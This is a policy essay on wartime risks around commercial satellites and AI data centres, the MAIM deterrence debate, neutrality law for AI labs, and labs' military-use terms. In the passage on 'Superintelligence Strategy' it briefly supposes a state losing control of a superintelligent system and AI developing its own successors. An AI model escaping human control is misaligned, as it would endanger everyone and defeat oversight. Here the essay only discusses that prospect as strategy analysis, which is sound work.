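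Entanglement is most dangerous when a system serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, studied the satellites, radars and communications that warn of attacks and carry orders. An enemy might hit one of these to gain an advantage in a conventional war and damage the victim's nuclear command system at the same time. Acton describes three ways in which this could lead to nuclear use:

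- Crisis instability: the victim fears losing its nuclear weapons unless it uses them soon.
- Misinterpreted warning: the victim takes the strike for the first stage of a nuclear attack.
- The damage-limitation window: the victim plans to destroy some of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, and fears that it will soon lose the sensors and communications it needs to do so.

Hacking is also dangerous because a state that finds an intruder in its early-warning network may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable the network.

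Ordinary military plans can lead to such strikes. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives the example of the Baltic states, where NATO has few troops and relies on sending reinforcements quickly. To give them time to arrive, the United States would probably strike command and communications sites deep inside Russia.

Kroenig and Massa think analysts greatly exaggerate the nuclear danger. They argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma, because leaders almost always have other options and deliberately starting a nuclear war is usually the worst choice. They also point to the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, in which states used or threatened systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war.

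Their first argument is strong against crisis instability but weaker against misinterpreted warning, where the leader believes that a nuclear attack has already begun. Acton also accepts that the United States could not disarm Russia or China with a first strike, and argues only that leaders might be reluctant to give up the attempt. The historical record is reassuring but short, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to use in 1991.

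No public evidence shows that any country runs its nuclear command system on a commercial cloud, and Acton's examples are mostly military satellites and radars. The danger with commercial clouds is that an enemy cannot tell what a data centre is used for. A US data centre cleared for top-secret work might hold supply records, intelligence on enemy missiles, or both. An enemy that bombed it to slow US air strikes could not know what else would stop working, or how Washington would interpret the loss.

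### When a provider grants or withdraws service

An army that gains or loses a commercial service may become much stronger or weaker overnight, but the change usually does not last because the weaker side adapts. The stronger side therefore has a reason to attack before its advantage fades. An army that expects to lose a service has a similar reason to act quickly while the service still works.

The closest example is Ukraine's attack in Zaporizhzhia region days after SpaceX cut off Russia's smuggled terminals, though Ukraine may have already planned it. The attack also came four years into the war. The mechanism would matter more in a crisis between states not yet fighting, but there is no known case of this.

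An adversary can also mistake a provider's decision for a signal from the provider's home state. If SpaceX had switched on coverage near Crimea in 2022, Russia might well have assumed that the White House had approved it. Even Ukraine, a partner with direct access to US officials, could not find out in October 2026 who had slowed down its terminals. *What Iran's Starlink Shutdown and Ukraine's Drone War Reveal* (2026) points out that US export controls regulate transfers of satellite technology but were not designed for decisions to deny service during a battle. No rule requires a company to warn anyone or to say whether a government asked it to act.

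### Defending a company abroad

An attack on a large US provider costs American investors money and may deprive US forces of a service they use, and both give the government a reason to respond, perhaps by force. Lawfare's *What Does Starlink's Participation in Ukrainian Defense Reveal About U.S. Space Policy?* argues that the United States must be ready to counter Russian actions against its commercial space companies. When Rezaei threatened the wealth of every American family, he also assumed that the US government would care about harm to American companies, but he hoped the threat would restrain it.

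It is unclear what response other states should expect. The Pentagon's 2022 defence strategy said the risk of inadvertent escalation in space was particularly high because of "unclear norms of behavior", according to Axios' *Commercial satellites are the next front in space war* (2022). *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) likewise leaves open how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be, because states' red lines on AI are unknown.

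*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, if someone attacks its AI infrastructure or steals a model's weights. Officials would work from a detailed and largely classified plan, while the public statement would be short and deliberately vaguer. A threat to impose sanctions over a damaged building is more believable than a threat to go to war. But a public commitment also makes it embarrassing for a president to do nothing, which can draw a government into a confrontation it would rather have avoided.

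This mechanism has the least supporting evidence. When Russian hackers disabled the US company Viasat's modems in 2022, the United States did not enter the war. The United States was already fighting Iran when drones hit Amazon facilities, so that case doesn't show how it would have responded in peacetime. Governments have many ways to respond to damage to a company's property, and seem likely to use force mainly when citizens die or the company's service is essential to their own military.

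### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Some strategists think states may attack AI data centres even if no army is using them. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes this argument, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends it against critics. Both papers concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state controlled such a system, it might develop weapons that made its rivals defenceless, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than wait.

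The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would start with spying and hacking, and would bomb data centres only if milder measures failed. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other in any case, and that talks, inspections and agreed steps would make such sabotage less likely to escalate.

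Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubts that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects AI progress to be gradual and uneven, with no obvious moment to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. That reason for doubt will weaken as AI improves.

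Other critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, also at RAND, argue that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because it would push the state towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on protection. David Abecassis thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most projections.

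*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that states cannot reliably see how far a rival's research has advanced. This is the hardest problem to answer. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They are right about that, but under their plan, a government would have to bomb another nuclear power based on what it can see. Inspections would help, but a state that is ahead has the most reason to refuse them.

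In a war, an attack meant to disrupt military operations could be hard to distinguish from one meant to cripple a country's AI industry, because the same data centre can run ordinary cloud services and train AI models. Two of the Yandex sites did both, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If China bombed such a site in the United States to disrupt military planning, Washington might think that Beijing was trying to cripple American AI permanently. It would then have much more reason to attack Chinese AI in return. Acton's concept of "misinterpreted warning" describes the same kind of mistake after an attack on a radar.

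### Why providers can also limit a war

Russia's wish to avoid a war with NATO has helped protect Ukraine's records in European data centres, but the presence of a US company did not deter Iran in the Gulf. The most likely explanation is that Iran was already at war with the United States, the country it would otherwise have had most reason to fear. Data stored abroad is well protected as long as the enemy is still trying to keep the host state's allies out of the war.

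Redundancy also protects providers by reducing what an attacker gains from each strike, as with Datagroup's backup sites in Ukraine and Starlink's thousands of satellites. An analysis published by Stanford Law School (2025) concluded that Russia could lawfully destroy Starlink satellites that helped Ukrainian forces, under certain circumstances and after weighing the harm to civilians, but had not done so. Beaulieu (2023) suggests that other states, including Russia, have apparently accepted military use of commercial satellites. "Accepted" is too strong, because Russia warned in 2022 that such satellites could become targets. It may have held back because it judged that an attack would do it more harm than good.

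Providers sometimes hold back. Musk did so twice in 2022, near Kherson and off Crimea, reportedly because he feared escalation. His decisions may have prevented a dangerous Russian response, but Russia might not have responded that way anyway. According to New Space Economy, his critics include retired US officers who think a businessman should not make that judgement for an army at war.

### Proposals to protect data centres

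The simplest proposal is to make data centres harder to destroy, as the UAE plans to do near Abu Dhabi. Mazarr favours this as part of a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which no country could gain much by striking first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient.

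Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, since a state that can no longer sabotage a project may decide to attack before construction is finished. That danger is different from the one posed by Iranian drones, against which a stronger roof is plainly sensible. Their warning is reasonable for a huge cluster training the most advanced models in a race between nuclear powers, though they also think such sites are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. Banks and hospitals need protection against threats like drones regardless of what happens with those clusters.

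Dispersal works for most cloud services because providers can copy their software to another city. The data centres themselves cannot move, and the Council on Foreign Relations contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October. Within one country, spreading sites out reduces the damage from each strike, though an attacker who is guessing at targets may hit more of them. Spreading them abroad can protect the data but gives more countries a stake in the war, and DIESL notes that it requires trustworthy allies. In Europe, a UN adviser has called for a slowdown in AI data centres while governments reconsider where to build them, according to Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026).

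Separate military sites would do most to reduce an enemy's guessing about which servers do military work. If the enemy believes that all of this work is in one guarded compound, it has no military reason to bomb a bank's servers elsewhere. But the army loses the concealment of shared buildings, and it has to convince an enemy that may suspect some work remains on the commercial cloud. If the compound is in a third country, bombing it can still bring that country into the war.

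Marking protected systems would help an attacker who wants to obey the law. The Red Cross has been developing a digital emblem to identify the computers of medical and humanitarian services, much as a red cross identifies an ambulance. The emblem could stop a military hacker from disabling a hospital's records by mistake. It would offer much less protection against a missile, because a hospital may rent only a few machines in a building with thousands of other customers, whose machines the emblem would not protect. Criminals and unscrupulous armies could also use the emblem to find the hospital's data.

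Governments could also promise not to strike. Mazarr wants the United States and China to pledge formally not to attack each other's AI development, but admits that neither would trust such a promise on its own. A modest precedent is the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear sites, under which they have exchanged lists of those sites every year since 1992. A list of data centres would be harder to agree on, because each government would want its own commercial sites included but would not want to spare a building that was helping to guide the other's missiles. A list limited to sites with no military customers might work, but cloud companies would have to let someone verify that the sites had none.

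Acton considers unilateral measures more promising than agreements while relations between the great powers are poor. The easiest is to make officers aware that an enemy may hit a shared system for a limited reason, and that their own strikes may look more threatening than they intend. He suggests giving one senior official responsibility for this. For commercial clouds, that official would need to know before a war starts which military tasks run in the same data centre, and at present the companies hold most of that information.

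## Whether a frontier AI lab can be neutral in a war

Neutrality is a legal status of states. A company can stay out of a war, but the law of neutrality places few duties on it directly and gives it no special protection for abstaining. The most relevant rules are in the Hague *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), which covers war on land.

Under Article 7, a neutral state does not have to stop private exporters from supplying either side with weapons or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet". Under Article 8, it does not have to stop the warring sides from using telegraph or telephone cables or radio equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. If it restricts any of this, Article 9 requires it to restrict both sides equally and to make sure that companies owning cables or radio equipment do the same.

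The convention also treats the nationals of a neutral state as neutral. They lose that status if they commit hostile acts or join an army, but not if they sell supplies, provided that neither they nor the goods come from enemy territory. Because the status depends on their country staying out of the war, an American lab cannot be neutral in this sense while the United States is fighting Iran, even if it refuses to work for the Pentagon.

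### How the 1907 rules fit an AI model

A lab that hands over a copy of a model's weights is doing something close to exporting goods, which Article 7 covers. A hosted model is harder to classify. An army can use one much as it might use a foreign telegraph line, sending a request to a data centre abroad and getting an answer back. But the model produces new information, such as a list of every place mentioned in a thousand intercepted calls, rather than just delivering a message the customer wrote.

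Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, draws a similar distinction about Microsoft's warnings to Ukraine of Russian cyberattacks. Tang considers the warnings "much more than raw data or communication", because Microsoft's analysts had worked out what the data meant. On that reasoning, a model that analyses intelligence for an army falls outside the telegraph rule. Tang criticises Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, who take a narrower view of war material and would treat even malware crossing a neutral country's networks as communication.

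Even if Article 8 did not cover a lab's model, a neutral state would not have to shut the lab down, because Article 7 is broad enough to cover most private sales. The government's own part in the deal matters more, because another Hague convention forbids neutral states from supplying war material "directly or indirectly". Tang reads this as including private help that a government facilitates or endorses, and concludes that the United States probably breached neutrality by endorsing Microsoft's help to Ukraine, although it could probably justify the breach as a lawful countermeasure against Russia.

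That conclusion depends on a strict view of neutrality. Some states, including the United States, hold that a neutral state may favour the victim of aggression. If they are right, Washington needed no further justification. But Tang's argument still shows why a lab's private decision to help a foreign army can become its government's problem. Frontier labs work closely with their home governments, so few of their wartime deals would be purely private.

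If Article 9 applied to hosted models, a neutral home state would have to stop a lab from cutting off one army while serving the other. SpaceX cut off one side in much this way in February 2026, when it blocked Russian Starlink terminals and kept Ukrainian ones running. Satellites also come under the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states internationally responsible for what their companies do in space, but no equivalent treaty covers AI models. The Lieber Institute's *The Risk of Commercial Actors in Outer Space* examines whether responsibility under the treaty could draw the United States into the war through Starlink.

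The convention also bars a warring state from setting up its own military radio station on neutral soil, or from using one it built there before the war and never opened to the public. A server hall reserved for one foreign army looks more like such a station than a public cloud does. Separating military from civilian computing, which protects civilians from attack, could therefore make a neutral host state's position worse. The comparison is imperfect because the hall is normally built and owned by the provider rather than the army.

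These rules leave a lab largely free to choose its customers. It can refuse all military work, serve every side equally, or serve its home state and allies, with or without limits of its own.

### Refusing all military work

OpenAI's usage policy once banned "military and warfare" uses. The company removed that phrase in January 2024 to allow work on cybersecurity tools for critical infrastructure, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the January 2024 revision only as making the policies "clearer" and adding "more service-specific guidance".

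OpenAI's ban on military use did not keep its models out of a war. The Israeli army began buying GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud in August 2023, five months before OpenAI changed its policy. A lab that sells through a cloud company can refuse military work only if the cloud company refuses it too.

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, Google announced that it would "not support the use of AI for weaponized systems" and accepted that it would have to pass up some government contracts. But it never refused all military work, and it continued to offer cybersecurity and office software. Google lost business by leaving Maven, and the project continued without it.

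Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 Google removed its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". Google now commits to human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". That commitment rules out unlawful weapons but not weapons in general.

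An enemy has more reason to believe a lab's refusal to do military work than any other promise the lab could make, because no contracts or embedded engineers contradict it. But the lab's home state may still try to compel it to help, and a cautious enemy will allow for that. An enemy may also disregard the refusal. Iran's list of 18 target companies in March 2026 included Tesla alongside the Pentagon's cloud suppliers, which suggests that Iran paid more attention to companies' nationality and fame than to their policies on military work.

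### Serving every side equally

In 2017 Brad Smith of Microsoft proposed that the technology industry become a neutral "Digital Switzerland". The following April, 34 companies, including Microsoft and Facebook, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to "protect all of our users and customers everywhere" and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises".

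The accord requires less than neutrality, since its members can still sell to armies. Microsoft could defend Ukraine's networks without breaking it. But Microsoft also suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, and Ukraine thanked the company for its help in the war, so it would be strange to compare Microsoft to Switzerland.

No leading American lab offers its services to both sides of a major war, and US sanctions and export controls would make that illegal in many cases. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to sell to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are based. Even cyber defence, which the accord's members promised to all their customers, now tends to depend on a country's alliances. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands among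 the countries with special access to its cyber tools.

Equal treatment can also have unequal effects. Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now argued on a panel that technology companies are "never neutral actors" in armed conflict, particularly where one side is much stronger, according to Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #255 Update Required Fixing Tech Sectors Role in Conflict* (2025). If SpaceX had cut off Starlink for both armies in February 2026, for example, Ukraine would have lost far more than Russia.

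### Serving the home state and its allies

The leading American labs have all moved towards serving the United States and its allies. They differ in the limits they set and, more importantly, in whether they can enforce them. Meta's entry in the table describes its policy as of 2025 for Llama, its family of open-weight models.

| Lab | Military use allowed | Stated limits | How the lab can enforce them |
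|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or automated high-stakes decisions | Its own cloud service, filters and security-cleared staff |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Says the system "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Reportedly has no veto over lawful operations |
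| xAI | "Any lawful purpose" | None known | Unknown |
| Meta | None in general, with exceptions for the US and allied governments | The licence itself | Cannot withdraw downloaded copies |
| Anthropic | Most lawful uses, before the Pentagon excluded it | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | The contract and the model's own refusals |

xAI comes closest to serving its home state without limits. Google's terms are not much stricter in practice. It confirmed in April 2026 that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models for classified work, a day after more than 580 employees had signed a letter against such a deal, according to The Next Web. The contract reportedly denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making" and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem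 Post. Reuters could not verify those terms.

A lab that takes this stance avoids the kind of fight with its own government that Anthropic has had, but foreign customers may see it as an arm of the state. Employees may also leave, although Fortune (2026) found that staff protest had much less effect on Google's management than in 2018. An enemy has no reason to regard the lab as neutral.

OpenAI presents itself as serving the military with limits. It announced its deal for classified networks on the same day that Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" as one of three red lines. The contract wording is weaker, since it forbids this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI answers that the contract applies those laws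 and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by rewriting its own rules.

OpenAI's limits also depend on where the model runs. The company serves the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps control of the filters, which it says lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic could not monitor the copies of Claude it handed over. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's claim, and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof of the company's assurances.

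Documents that the same outlet later obtained in a lawsuit raised further doubts. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract update for an earlier OpenAI project that asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Whether or not the final text included the phrase, the request shows what the Pentagon wanted.

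In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for all its national security work. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, uses of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability", and help with war crimes. But they allow offensive military operations, and "targeting-related uses are therefore not categorically disallowed". The system can act without a person approving each action, as long as people have set limits such as the type of target, the area and the duration. OpenAI also accepts that its visibility into sensitive work "may appropriately be limited", which is hard to reconcile with its February promise to verify the red lines itself.

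Ordinary customers get much stricter terms. Under the policy in force since 20 November, they may not use OpenAI's services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", and they need the company's approval for any national security purpose. OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to its rules case by case.

These limits would do little to persuade an enemy that a lab was neutral. They mostly protect the home state's citizens from surveillance and keep people responsible for the use of force. It makes little difference to an Iranian officer that an American approved a strike, or that the model that helped plan it is barred from spying on Americans. Anthropic suffered serious consequences for its limits, but it never claimed to be neutral. Amodei has long argued that democracies should use AI to stay militarily ahead of autocracies.

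### Chinese companies

American officials have accused several Chinese companies of helping one side in other countries' wars. In January 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Spacety, a satellite company, saying it had supplied radar images of Ukraine that helped Russia's Wagner mercenaries fight there. In April 2025 the State Department said that Chang Guang Satellite Technology was supporting attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement on US interests. Both companies denied the accusations. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that the AI company DeepSeek was supporting China's military and intelligence services, though China was not at war.

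The accusations come from a rival government that has published little of its evidence. If the accusation about Spacety is true, Article 7 would still have permitted China to allow a purely private sale of images, just as it permits the United States to let companies sell to Ukraine. If Beijing had arranged or encouraged the sale, that would raise a question about China's neutrality. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. American companies face a milder version of the same suspicion because Washington also has legal powers to direct them.

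### Models that nobody can take back

An open-weight model comes closest to serving every side equally, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The developer doesn't have to choose between two armies and may never learn that either is using its model. An army's use of a Chinese open-weight model is therefore not evidence that the Chinese company helped that army.

Meta's experience with Llama shows how little a licence can do to prevent military use of a model that others can copy. Its policy for Llama prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some from a Chinese military academy, had adapted an early Llama model to answer military questions. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not delete their copy. Three days later, Meta said US national security agencies and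 their contractors could use Llama, and it later extended the exception to allied governments. Before the first exception, companies that respected the licence had been withholding the model from the US government, even though the prohibition had not stopped the researchers in China.

A developer can limit an open-weight model mainly before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. A determined army may be able to add some of it back through further training. After release, the developer can only decline to publish the next version.

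Publishing a model gives an enemy less reason to attack or threaten its developer, because an army that already has a copy can keep using it and the developer cannot withdraw it. The data centre where the army runs its copy becomes a more valuable target than the developer. A developer loses much of this protection if it goes on to help the army adapt the model.

### Should a lab try to be neutral?

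The main objection to a lab's neutrality is that nobody elected its executives. An elected government decides whether to fight, and courts and legislators can hold it to account, while a chief executive answers mostly to shareholders. War on the Rocks warns that a company's decision can amount to "a de facto veto on the military operations of a sovereign state". OpenAI similarly argues in its principles that democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should settle how governments use AI.

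This objection is strong against a company that cuts off a service in the middle of a battle, as SpaceX reportedly did near Kherson. It is weaker against one that declines to sell, because the government can usually buy from a competitor. It also assumes that legislators have set rules, but in April 2026 Congress was still far from passing any for military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Until Congress does, an "any lawful use" contract leaves most of the decisions to the Pentagon. Democratic control also does little for people in the country under attack, who have no vote in the lab's home country.

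Neutrality can also mean abandoning the victim of an invasion. If Microsoft and Amazon had refused to take sides in February 2022, Ukraine would have found it harder to save its records. A company that values neutrality for its own sake must either accept that result or make exceptions for some wars and so cease to be neutral.

The best commercial argument for neutrality is that it could reassure foreign customers. A hospital in India or a bank in Brazil might hesitate to build its systems on a lab's models if the lab openly gives priority to the Pentagon and US allies, since a quarrel with Washington could cut off its access or make the service a target. A neutral lab could promise such customers stability, but that promise would be only as reliable as the lab's ability to resist its home government, and the US government can restrict exports of a model regardless of what the lab has promised.

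Staff at a lab that does no military work would probably be somewhat safer too, mostly because none of its engineers would be in command posts. Running its models in other companies' data centres weakens this protection. Claude runs on Amazon's cloud, and Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi cluster that Iran singled out, is meant to serve OpenAI. A lab could refuse all military work and still lose its servers because of another customer in the same building, or because the attacker wanted to hurt an American company. To avoid this, it would have to own its data centres or insist on sites without military tenants.

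The law professor Arturo Carrillo suggests a more modest goal in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place?* (2022). He argues that technology companies in wartime don't simply have to "choose a side" and should instead judge every government's demands against the same humanitarian and human rights law. He was writing mainly about censorship and access to personal data, but a lab could apply the same test to military customers. It could work for its own country's army and still refuse to help any army bomb civilians.

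This is more realistic than neutrality for a lab whose home state goes to war. But the lab would have to know what its customers were doing, and most companies seem reluctant to discuss the subject. When a human rights group surveyed 104 technology companies linked to Israel or the Palestinian territories about their checks, only 4 per cent responded, according to Digital Watch. A similar survey about Russia and Ukraine had a response rate of 26 per cent.

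OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon does more than most to show a lab how the military uses its models, because OpenAI's filters run on every request and its security-cleared engineers work alongside the military. It also ties the company more closely to military operations, since an engineer who checks whether a strike plan breaks the rules is much more directly involved in the fighting than one who only sold a copy of the model.
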